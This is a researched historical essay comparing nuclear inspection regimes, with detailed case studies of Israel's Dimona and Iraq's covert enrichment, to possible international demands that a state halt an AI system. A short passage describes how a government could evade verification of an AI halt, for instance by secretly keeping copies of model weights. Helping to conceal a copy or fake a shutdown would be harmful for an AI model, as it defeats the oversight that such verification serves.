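# How States Have Resisted Nuclear Inspection, and What It Suggests about Demands to Halt an AI System

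## Nuclear inspections and the demand to halt an AI system

A shutdown demand is a call by other states or an international body for a state to stop training or running a particular AI system and to prove that it has stopped. They might make one because they fear that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and that the damage would cross borders. No government has yet received such a demand. Treaty drafts that would provide for one have circulated since 2023, but none has taken effect, so they don't show how a state would respond.

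The closest precedent for demands to halt an AI system is the history of nuclear inspection. For more than fifty years, outsiders have asked governments to show that a technology with ordinary civilian uses is not also being used to make weapons, which has meant inspecting buildings that governments would often rather keep private. Some governments resisted strongly. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, names five members of the main nuclear treaty that covertly tried to acquire nuclear weapons: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of inspections in Iraq, South Africa, Libya and North Korea, concluded that technical capability "was never the limiting factor." The outcome depended mostly on whether the inspected state wanted to show that it was complying. South Africa and Libya did, and inspectors finished reasonably fast, while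 in Iraq and North Korea the work dragged on or never ended. If the same holds for AI, the behavior of governments deserves at least as much attention as the monitoring equipment.

### What a state signs up to

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five members qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept inspection of its nuclear material (Article III). In exchange, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

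The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are not required to accept inspections. Each has volunteered some civilian plants, partly, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), to ease concerns that inspection would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. This matters for AI because the United States and China, which build most of the strongest AI systems, both accept nuclear inspection only voluntarily.

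The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out the inspections. It works with the United Nations but is not under UN control. Its 35-state Board of Governors judges whether a country is keeping its obligations.

Each member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Safeguards are the accounting, cameras, seals, samples and visits that the IAEA uses to check a state's declarations. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities under the state's control, including material it has not declared. A state therefore breaks the agreement if it has an undeclared site (a place with nuclear work that it has not reported), even if inspectors have no practical way to find it.

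The procedure begins with a declaration. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, the state sends in a report of all its nuclear material. It also supplies design details for each plant, and the IAEA divides the plants into "material balance areas," zones whose contents and traffic the operator must measure. After that the work is a stock audit:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

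Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30. According to its records, it should have 110 kilograms left. If it measures only 107, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The missing plutonium could be stuck in pipes and filters, or the measurements could be wrong. It could also have been diverted, which is the inspectors' term for moving material from peaceful use into weapons or to unknown purposes.

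A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. The IAEA's glossary also gives estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into bomb components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA uses these times to plan its checks, aiming to detect a diversion before the components exist.

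Accounting cannot reliably detect losses smaller than its margin of error, though. A plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could lose 8 kilograms, one significant quantity, within that margin.

Between visits, inspectors use seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the nuclear material is. An intact seal lets an inspector rely on last year's measurement without opening the container. If someone breaks the seal or switches the camera off for a few months, the inspector has to measure again, and the new measurement shows only what is there now. Georgia Tech's *What happens when a country seeks to develop a peaceful nuclear energy program?* points out that access after a gap will not necessarily clear up what happened during it. So even without expelling inspectors, a state can do lasting harm to their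 ability to verify that it is keeping an agreement.

### How far inspectors can go

Routine inspections are tightly limited. Under the IAEA's model agreement, inspectors on a routine visit may go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants and to the records. They usually give a day's or a week's notice, depending on the material, although the IAEA may make some visits unannounced. Routine inspection of a reactor is capped at 50 person-days a year. Inspectors may not run any equipment or give orders to the staff, so they have to ask if they want an operator to do something.

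When the state's information and explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, which may reach places outside the agreed list. The two sides must first consult, and the IAEA obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State." If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay. A state that ignores this call defies the Board, but the inspectors still don't have access.

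The Additional Protocol is a separate agreement that widens these rights. The Board approved the model text in 1997, after inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden from them before 1991. A state that accepts it reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can also ask for access at short notice, with as little as two hours' warning for a building on a site where they are already working. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the minimum notice for places the state never declared as 24 hours, for "any location specified by the Agency." This is close to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place the state did not offer for inspection. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces with cloth and test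 it for traces of past nuclear work.

Even these rights are limited. The state can insist on "managed access" to protect commercial secrets and sensitive designs, as long as the inspectors can still do their job. If it cannot provide access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA some other way, perhaps at a neighboring location.

The protocol is also optional. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counted 143 protocols in force as of October 2024 in its survey *Additional Protocol* (2021, since updated). Iran had signed in 2003 but never brought its protocol into force. Israel and North Korea had not begun to negotiate one. The versions that Russia and China accepted give inspectors no physical access to any facility, and the American version excludes activities of direct national security significance.

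### From the Board to the Security Council, or out of the treaty

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes how a suspicion becomes an international case. Inspectors report to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the Board, which decides whether to formally find the state non-compliant. If it does, it should call on the state to remedy the violation, and it must report the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still does not comply, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance to it (Fisher 2023). The Security Council decides on binding sanctions.

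Under the model agreement, the Board may report a state if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" and the state has had a reasonable chance to offer reassurance. The Board does not need evidence of a bomb or missing plutonium, so on paper much of the burden of proof falls on the inspected government.

In practice, reporting is slower and more political. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) describes the duty to report non-compliance as compulsory, but counted only six cases up to that year. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, but referring Iran to the Security Council took a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. That resolution passed in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board passes resolution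 reporting Iran UN Security Council* (2026). Even then, CTV News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* judged specific UN penalties unlikely, because Russia and China hold vetoes. The referral came fifteen months after the finding, which is a long delay when a program can move in weeks.

Refusing inspection can also benefit a state. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* found that the importance of stopping weapons programs gave the inspected state more bargaining power, since the IAEA and leading governments were reluctant to give up on a mission that might yet succeed. When a state refused access, they had a reason to bargain, most of all with North Korea.

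A state can also leave the NPT under Article X if it "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all other members and the Security Council, and state which events it means. The text lets the departing state judge whether those events meet the standard, though lawyers dispute whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Withdrawal also ends inspectors' rights under a comprehensive safeguards agreement on the 1972 model, which lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty.

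### Opening, stopping and proving

People who argue about nuclear programs often treat three demands as one: to open a site, to stop an activity, and to prove that the activity has stopped.

Safeguards mainly require a state to give inspectors access, not to stop work. A state can enrich uranium for reactor fuel in full view of the IAEA's cameras without breaking any rule, because Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects peaceful work. Inspectors have no power to shut anything down, so a demand to stop has to come from elsewhere, usually the Security Council or a negotiated deal. A halt is also harder to prove, because the state must convince outsiders both that this plant is idle and that no other plant has taken over its work. The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration (whether everything on the list is true) and its completeness (whether everything is on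 the list), and completeness has caused most of the trouble. Iraq, for example, had little left to stop after 1991 but still could not convince its accusers.

A demand to halt an AI system would require a government to give outsiders some access to its data centers, halt the system, and show that no copy was running elsewhere. The government could easily grant one part and withhold the rest. For instance, it could announce a halt but let nobody check it, or give tours of a data center that keeps running.

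Proof would be difficult because of how AI systems are stored and run. Developers train and run them on compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers that house them. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Inspectors could monitor compute somewhat as they monitor a nuclear plant, since they could count the chips, and a large data center is a conspicuous building that uses a lot of electricity. Weights are unlike anything the IAEA accounts for. Nuclear accounting depends on the fact that removing 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kilograms short, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A government could delete a model in front of witnesses and secretly keep another copy. Watching the chips would help only so much, because the same chips can run a forbidden system one day and a permitted one the next.

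### Four responses, as an outsider would see them

Governments seldom announce how they intend to resist, so it makes sense to define each response by what someone outside the country could observe.

Delay means agreeing to inspection or a halt but postponing it so that work can continue. Outsiders see negotiations, signatures, perhaps some real access, and deadlines that slip while the stockpile grows. For quite a while, this can look like slow but honest compliance.

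Concealment means hiding sites, material or records from inspectors while claiming to comply. While it succeeds, the state appears compliant and its records appear to be in order. The IAEA's glossary lists techniques such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. Concealment is usually discovered by means other than routine safeguards, which did not expose the Iraqi, South African or Libyan programs. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* traces their exposure to a war, the government's own admission, and an announcement after secret talks, respectively.

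Withdrawal, leaving the agreement that gives inspectors their rights, is the easiest form of resistance to recognize. The state sends a dated letter, then the seals are removed and the inspectors leave.

Refusal to acknowledge means neither confirming nor denying that the program exists, so there is nothing agreed to inspect. Outsiders see no declaration of the program and no agreement that covers the site, and they get the same stock answer to every question. This tactic especially suits a state outside the treaty, because the Board cannot find that it broke a promise it never made.

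A government could also refuse openly, admitting to the program and rejecting the demand outright. None of the four states discussed below relied mainly on open refusal, but a government facing a demand to shut down an AI system could still choose it.

States combine these responses and switch between them. A state that is delaying may also be hiding something, and one that has been hiding something may leave the treaty when inspectors get close. Israel is the main example of refusal to acknowledge, Iraq of concealment, North Korea of withdrawal and Iran of delay, but these are only the most distinctive parts of what each government did.

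## Israel from 1958: a program never acknowledged

Israel began building its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, around 1958, ten years before the NPT opened for signature. It has never joined the treaty, so the IAEA has never had a legal right to enter the site. For most of the 1960s the United States tried to look inside anyway, relying on its influence over a friendly government. Most of what historians know about that effort comes from American files published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. Israel has released far less, so historians partly have to guess at its leaders' reasoning.

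### A reactor and a hidden plant

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, returned to power in 1955 and wanted to know whether the country could produce nuclear explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defense ministry. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes Peres looking for a supplier who would sell Israel nearly everything, rather than reinventing the technology at home.

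In 1956 Israel asked the United States, one possible supplier, for help with a 10-megawatt reactor. It would use natural uranium and heavy water, a form of water that lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. American officials replied that such a reactor could make plutonium, so they would require strict safeguards. Israel dropped the request. It later accepted a much smaller American research reactor at Soreq, which gave it a real civilian project to cite.

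France asked fewer questions, and in the fall of 1956, as France and Israel prepared to attack Egypt over the Suez Canal, French officials agreed to supply a small research reactor. Over the next year Peres negotiated for a large plutonium-producing reactor instead, similar to a French one at Marcoule, and the two sides signed the agreement in October 1957. Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water in 1959, on condition that Israel use it peacefully.

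A reactor produces plutonium inside its uranium fuel, but making a bomb requires dissolving the used fuel and chemically extracting the plutonium in a reprocessing, or separation, plant. Dimona's plans included an underground one, six stories deep, from the start. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), which reproduces a National Security Archive study, reports that Israel bought the plant from the French company Saint-Gobain under a separate contract. The company kept working on it even after President Charles de Gaulle ended official French involvement in 1960. Very few people in either country knew about the plant, and hiding it became Israel's main problem once Americans started asking to visit.

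### How Dimona became public

American officials had early clues and missed them. In April 1958 the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission mentioned plans for an "experimental nuclear reactor" to an American diplomat, and analysts assumed this meant Soreq. In June 1959 Norway told an American official about the heavy water, but the memo never got past mid-level officials. The earliest known American document that mentions Dimona dates from August 1960 and reports a tip from an employee of the company that had installed the Soreq reactor.

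The following month, the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, took a helicopter tour of the Negev and asked about a large construction site. His host, a treasury official named Addy Cohen, told him it was a textile plant. More than fifty years later Cohen said he had made this up on the spot, though there really was a textile plant near Dimona.

Cohen and Burr think that if the United States had discovered Dimona a year or two earlier, it could have pressured France and Norway while there was still little to protect, and the project might have ended.

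On December 8, 1960, American intelligence agencies concluded that "plutonium production for weapons is at least one major purpose" of the site. The next day Secretary of State Christian Herter showed the Israeli ambassador photographs of the reactor and asked for an explanation. Newspapers soon reported the story. On December 21 Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that Israel was building a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science, "exclusively for peaceful purposes."

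Ben-Gurion admitted that the reactor existed but lied about its purpose. In these years Israel was concealing its program in the ordinary sense, not yet refusing to acknowledge it. Its refusal to confirm or deny developed gradually out of this cover story.

President Dwight Eisenhower's officials publicly welcomed Israel's assurances. They did not believe them, but they had only weeks left in office, and they considered withholding economic aid before apparently deciding against it. They privately encouraged Israel to admit American scientists and put Dimona under IAEA safeguards. Israel agreed to the scientists' visits but never accepted the safeguards.

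### Kennedy's letters

John F. Kennedy cared more about the issue than Eisenhower had. American scientists first visited Dimona in May 1961 and returned for 45 minutes in September 1962. Cohen and Burr call these visits "stage-managed tours" in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*.

By early 1963 intelligence analysts expected the reactor to start up within the year, and thought that at full capacity it could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Kennedy's officials wanted two visits a year because an operator seeking as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible would change the fuel about every six months, compared with about every two years for a reactor used only for research. With one visit a year, the operator could load and remove a full set of fuel between inspections.

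The American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, made the request on April 2, 1963. Ben-Gurion asked to put off discussing it until after Passover. He then wrote Kennedy long letters about other things, chiefly a new Arab federation pledged to "the liberation of Palestine" and the danger of another Holocaust. He proposed a joint American and Soviet guarantee of the region's borders and, when Kennedy turned that down, a security treaty with the United States. The National Security Archive (2019), which published the full correspondence, suggests that Ben-Gurion was explaining indirectly why Israel needed Dimona.

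Kennedy kept pressing the issue. In May he warned that America's commitment to Israel would be "seriously jeopardized in the public opinion of this country" if people thought his government could not get "reliable information" about Israel's nuclear work. Ben-Gurion replied on May 27 that visits like the earlier ones could continue, but asked to wait until the reactor started up. He wrote that there was nothing to see yet except construction.

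In his next letter, dated June 15, Kennedy repeated the warning and set a timetable: one visit that summer, another in June 1964, and one every six months after that, with access to every part of the site. Ben-Gurion resigned before Barbour could deliver the letter. Some Israeli politicians thought Kennedy's pressure had contributed to the resignation, and others dismissed the idea.

Levi Eshkol, the new prime minister, received nearly the same letter on July 5, less than ten days after taking office. It was extremely blunt for a letter between friendly governments, and several of Eshkol's advisers read it as an ultimatum. But Kennedy never specified what he would do if Israel refused, such as cancelling an arms sale or cutting aid. He also had no legal basis for the demand. The United States had not helped build Dimona, and Israel had broken no international law or agreement, according to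 a National Security Archive commentary on the letter. Eshkol saw the weakness and asked Barbour whether Washington also planned to inspect India.

After nearly seven weeks of consultations, Eshkol agreed on August 19 to one visit late in 1963. He wrote that another in mid-1964 could be discussed and that he was confident the two governments could agree on a schedule, but he did not promise two visits a year. George Ball, a senior State Department official, noticed the omission and recommended that Kennedy answer as if Eshkol had made that promise. Kennedy did roughly that, thanking Eshkol for agreeing to "regular visits." His reply ended the quarrel, but the United States never got its six-monthly schedule.

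### What the visitors saw

Americans made eight visits in all, including one a year from 1964 to 1969. (The Jewish Virtual Library text says nine.) The visitors were government scientists with experience in reactors and arms control. The US Atomic Energy Commission had kept its regular safeguards inspectors out of the visits because other countries might take them for spies.

Israel insisted that the Americans were guests. Before the 1965 visit, the State Department asked for two full days, access to all operating records, and permission to take independent measurements. Eshkol refused, saying this would turn the visit into an "inspection" and prejudice Israeli sovereignty. The team got one Saturday. In its report, published by the National Security Archive (1965), the team acknowledged that it could not see every facility in ten and a half hours, but called the visit a "satisfactory basis"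 for judging what was going on.

Eshkol had also tried to postpone that visit until after Israel's election in November 1965, which would have left the site unvisited for about two years. American analysts calculated that in two years the reactor could produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for perhaps two test devices. They dismissed the election as a "pretext," apparently wrongly, since Eshkol was worried about his rivals at home and the visits were not slowing the program.

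Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each team, according to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025). The Americans already knew about the reactor and were shown it, so the staff worked to disguise its purpose. The director, Manes Pratt, described Dimona as a training center for a future nuclear power industry. In 1964 the visitors saw an empty space, about 50 feet by 50, set aside for a small pilot reprocessing plant. Eshkol's science adviser told them he hoped to build it in a year or two. Historians do not know whether this was a deliberate decoy, but it would have been a clever one, because seeing an empty space upstairs for a future plant made it harder to imagine that one was already working downstairs.

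The visitors also heard that the reactor had started up on December 26, 1963, weeks before they arrived, but the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission's Hebrew website gives the date as July 1963. In 1965 Pratt said the used fuel would probably go back to France, but none ever did. Israel reprocessed it every six months, the same interval that had worried Kennedy's officials.

The table compares the teams' findings with the program's actual progress, as Cohen and Burr and the Jewish Virtual Library text reconstruct it.

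| Visit | What the American team reported | What Israel was doing |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | Research is the present aim; a first device is two or three years away from any decision to build one | Building the underground separation plant |
| January 1965 | "No near term possibility" of a weapons program | Completing the plant, at some point that year |
| 1966 | No evidence of weapons work, but a "bare possibility" that the reactor has made about 3 kilograms of plutonium | Beginning to produce weapons-grade plutonium |
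| April 1967 | No reprocessing plant "in existence or under construction" | Weeks away from assembling its first devices |

Some of the Americans understood how little these visits could establish. Algie Wells of the Atomic Energy Commission warned in 1963 that without Dimona's internal records, visitors could not account for its nuclear material or rule out military use. The 1964 team proposed more intrusive methods for future visits but added that even these "would not prove that the facility was being used only for peaceful purposes." By 1967 the reports no longer included such caveats. Eshkol had told colleagues he was afraid that the scientists would find the plant and expose him as a liar to the American president.

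### What American intelligence suspected

On December 2, 1960, a joint committee of American atomic intelligence experts correctly reported that the project included a "plutonium separation plant." Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call it the only known American intelligence report to say so unequivocally before the late 1960s. Later analysts ignored it, and nobody has explained why. They assumed that Israel would have to make a new political decision to build such a plant, that construction would take about two years, and that the United States would probably notice.

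They were suspicious of Israel. A May 1963 estimate predicted that Israel would try to produce a weapon within several years "unless deterred by outside pressure," and that a first test would most likely come in 1966. After the 1965 visit, the State Department listed its reasons for suspicion, including Israel's refusal to discuss where it bought uranium and its purchase of French missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. Robert Webber, the science attaché at the embassy in Tel Aviv, was convinced that Israel wanted a bomb and hinted that it was staging a deception. But none of the doubters seem to have guessed that the plant already existed.

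In February 1967 Israeli sources told the embassy that Israel had finished a separation plant at Dimona, or was about to, and was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought parts of this were plausible and wanted the next visitors to look into it. The visitors went in April and found nothing, but it is unclear whether they ever saw the bureau's memo.

About a month later, as war with Egypt approached, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices. It planned to set one off as a demonstration if the country's survival was in danger. Outsiders learned of this only in 2017, when a participant's testimony was published after his death.

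The National Security Archive concludes that the visits "evidently had little prohibitive or deterrent impact." I would be tempted to go further

 and say that they helped Israel, because each clean report made the next suspicion easier to dismiss.

### The dispute over "introduce"

On April 2, 1963, the day Barbour first asked for regular visits, Peres was at the White House on other business when Kennedy called him in and questioned him about Israel's nuclear work. Peres answered, "We will not introduce nuclear weapons to the region ..." He later said he had improvised because he didn't want to reveal a secret or tell an outright lie. Israel has used versions of the sentence ever since.

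Eshkol also saw vagueness about Dimona as a way to deter Egypt. Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, wanted to tell Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Dimona was peaceful. Eshkol objected that a worried Nasser was less likely to attack. Johnson replied that a worried Nasser might attack Dimona first or speed up his own arms program. Eshkol gave way during a visit to Washington in June 1964, although no record has surfaced that Johnson passed the message on.

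The wording became a serious problem in November 1968, when Israel signed a contract for American F-4 Phantom jets that repeated its promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons. American negotiators wanted "introduce" to cover mere possession, but Israel disagreed. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon in a July 1969 memo quoted by Ynetnews that the Israelis plainly thought the promise allowed them to possess such weapons.

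Several of Nixon's senior officials wanted to press Israel by withholding the jets. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, warned that failing to use this leverage would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel," according to papers released by the National Security Archive. Nixon refused, so Packard and Elliot Richardson of the State Department made their requests to the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, without that leverage on July 29, 1969. They asked that Israel sign the NPT, limit its missiles, and confirm, in the words of the State Department's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), that not introducing nuclear weapons "means it will not possess such weapons." Rabin suggested leaving the requests to the coming meeting between Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir.

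Nixon and Meir met on September 26. No written record of the conversation is available, and The Washington Times (2009) reported that no single document sets out what they agreed. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later papers that Meir promised not to test a weapon, declare one or let one become visible, and that in return Nixon stopped pressing her.

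In October Rabin answered that Israel would not become a nuclear power and would decide about the NPT after its election. Kissinger settled for a private assurance that Israel would remain a non-nuclear state, without insisting on the word "possess." He told Nixon that this assurance would give the administration a "rationale for standing down." In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the treaty.

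The visits ended too. In July 1969 Israel restricted the American team so tightly that it could not make a full examination, and Meir turned down Barbour's request for another visit. The White House then dropped the arrangement without telling the officials who ran it, one of whom was still trying to schedule a visit in June 1970.

### Why the silence lasted

In October 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Dimona, described its secret plant to the *Sunday Times* of London. Francis Perrin, who headed France's atomic energy program when it sold Israel the reactor, then confirmed that Dimona had been a weapons project from the start. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In February 2025, Cohen and Burr wrote that Israel still refused to confirm or deny having nuclear weapons, and that no American president since Nixon had acknowledged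 them.

Israel has left a widely known program unacknowledged for half a century, which would normally be hard. Staying outside the NPT helped, because Israel had no treaty to violate. It had promised Norway that it would use the heavy water peacefully, but that was a contract between two governments, and Norway had also wanted the sale kept quiet.

The silence also suited the United States. An American president who acknowledged an Israeli bomb would have had to punish an ally or explain why he was not doing so. When a congressman asked the State Department in 1975 what it knew, American intelligence was already convinced that Israel had the bomb. The department would not say so, partly because officials feared that a leaked statement "would have the effect of fact" in the Middle East. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* explains that the political scientist Vipin Narang classes Israel's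 program as "sheltered pursuit" because of this American protection.

Israel's rivals may also have found it convenient that Israel didn't acknowledge its bomb. If it had, Arab governments would have come under pressure to build their own, seek Soviet protection or attack, and they were able to put off that choice. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes mainly from what American officials expected Arab leaders to do.

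All of this protected a bomb that Israel already had. While Israel was still building one, it relied on a cover story, a hidden plant and a good deal of stalling, because silence would not have been enough.

### Critics and defenders

Critics of the arrangement see a double standard. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Both countries belonged to the NPT and had declared plants under IAEA inspection, while the IAEA has never inspected Dimona. Critics also object that nobody has been held accountable for the policy. Congress could not get a clear answer in 1975, and even Barbour and the State Department's senior Middle East official asked for a record of what Nixon had promised Meir and did not get one.

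Defenders of the bargain reply that it produced restraint. Israel has never declared a weapon or announced a test, and Kissinger argued that its private assurance amounted to accepting the central obligation of the NPT. His argument is hard to take at face value because he knew how Israel interpreted its promises. The defenders' better argument is that Israel's silence put less pressure on its neighbors to respond. But Eshkol had wanted Egypt to worry, and Iraq, Libya and Syria all later sought nuclear weapons in secret. Egypt, whose reaction most concerned Kennedy and Johnson, never built a nuclear weapon.

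## Iraq before 1991: a hidden program beside inspected sites

Unlike Israel, Iraq signed the NPT, in 1968, and accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. It violated these commitments for most of the 1980s while remaining a member in good standing. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research center about 20 miles south of Baghdad, and checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists elsewhere on the site were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb.

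### The French reactor

The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, describes how Iraq asked France in the mid-1970s for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, and in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, Osirak, instead. Osirak sat in a pool of ordinary water and was a much poorer source of plutonium. France went ahead with the sale after Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, declared that September that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon."

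To make plutonium, Iraq would have had to place extra uranium in or around Osirak's core, where spare neutrons would convert some of it. The CIA thought this might yield 1 kilogram a year. Iraq's own scientists estimated 2, the French about 4 and the Israelis about 8. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, so the reactor would have needed between one and eight years to make enough for a bomb, depending on the estimate.

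Reiter doubts that Iraq could have done this unnoticed. By his account, one bomb would have required some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and IAEA inspectors were to come every two to four weeks. The work would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have withheld. Critics such as Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, replied that Iraq could shut the inspectors out on a pretext. It had done so for a few months in 1980, after Iranian jets bombed the site, by claiming that the building was unsafe. But some French technicians stayed during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

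Israel was unwilling to rely on inspectors. In April 1979, its agents used explosives to damage the core of Iraq's Osirak reactor at a French factory. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had operated. The UN Security Council condemned the raid and, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*, called on Israel to put its own nuclear program under IAEA safeguards.

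### Staying in the treaty

Three months after the raid, Saddam, by then president, brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist imprisoned since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Jafar eventually ran the nuclear program. He also talked Saddam out of leaving the NPT, arguing that Iraq's enemies would take withdrawal as proof of its intentions. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said, in the version Reiter quotes.

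The treaty gave Iraq good cover, because IAEA inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins and outsiders could conclude that Iraq's nuclear ambitions had ended with it. Meanwhile the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis how to disperse industrial sites and hide the sites' heat from reconnaissance.

Iraq tried to buy a replacement reactor and failed, then secretly designed its own but never built it. The other route to a bomb was enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and Iraq wanted 93 percent. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions but weighs about 1 percent more. Most enrichment methods sort the atoms by that difference in weight. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, by the former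 inspector David Albright (1997), Iraq eventually tried five methods, but only two got far.

### Magnets from the 1940s

Iraq's first choice, late in 1981, was electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS. Operators vaporize a uranium compound, give the uranium atoms an electric charge, and fire them as a beam through a strong magnetic field, which bends the beam into a curve. The heavier atoms follow a slightly wider curve, so pockets at the far end can catch the two isotopes separately. In Iraq's largest machines, the curve had a radius of 1.2 meters, which put the isotopes only about 1.5 centimeters apart after half a turn.

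The method is slow because a beam carries so few atoms. Even running as designed, each large machine would have collected only about 14 grams of uranium-235 a month. Iraq therefore planned to install 70 of them at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, with 20 smaller machines to finish the enrichment. Together they were supposed to make about 13 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year.

The United States had used EMIS to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of the technology. This was the main attraction for Iraq, whose scientists could learn the method from published papers. Export controls did not cover the main equipment, and Iraqi workshops could make the prototypes. The machines had no fast-moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers, and if one broke down, the others could keep running. EMIS was expensive, needed a lot of workers and wasted uranium, but these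 drawbacks mattered less to a government that wanted a few bombs than to a company selling reactor fuel.

Iraq signed a contract with a Yugoslav firm in 1987 to build the Tarmiya buildings for about $110 million. The plant needed a lot of electricity, so the builders buried the power lines. They also did not put up a security fence, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Iraq built a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, some 200 kilometers to the northwest, so that one plant might survive if an enemy found the other. It used no foreign contractors there.

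The machines worked badly. Parts short-circuited, components didn't fit, and the beams stayed weaker than planned. By September 1990 Tarmiya had only eight of its 90 machines, and in their best month they ran at about 5 percent of their design output. The whole EMIS effort, including the experimental machines at Tuwaitha, produced about 1,300 grams of low-enriched uranium. This contained roughly 75 grams of uranium-235, far less than the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity.

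### Centrifuges from Germany

A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules press toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas only slightly, a plant links hundreds of them in a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next.

Iraq's planners had ruled out centrifuges in 1981 as too difficult. The rotors need special steel or carbon fiber and must stay balanced at around 60,000 revolutions per minute. But in 1987 a team under Mahdi Obeidi, who had fallen out with Jafar, began work on them at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad.

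Albright considers German help the key to the team's progress. H+H Metalform, a German company already helping Iraq's missile makers, put Obeidi in touch with centrifuge specialists. In August 1988 two of them came to Baghdad with secret design drawings. A third, Karl Heinz Schaab, supplied about 40 carbon-fiber rotors and, by the Iraqis' account, helped assemble the first prototype. By July 1990 the team was testing a machine with uranium gas. The official goal was 1,000 centrifuges by 1994, which would make 10 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. The head of the program later told Albright that 1997 or 1998 was more likely.

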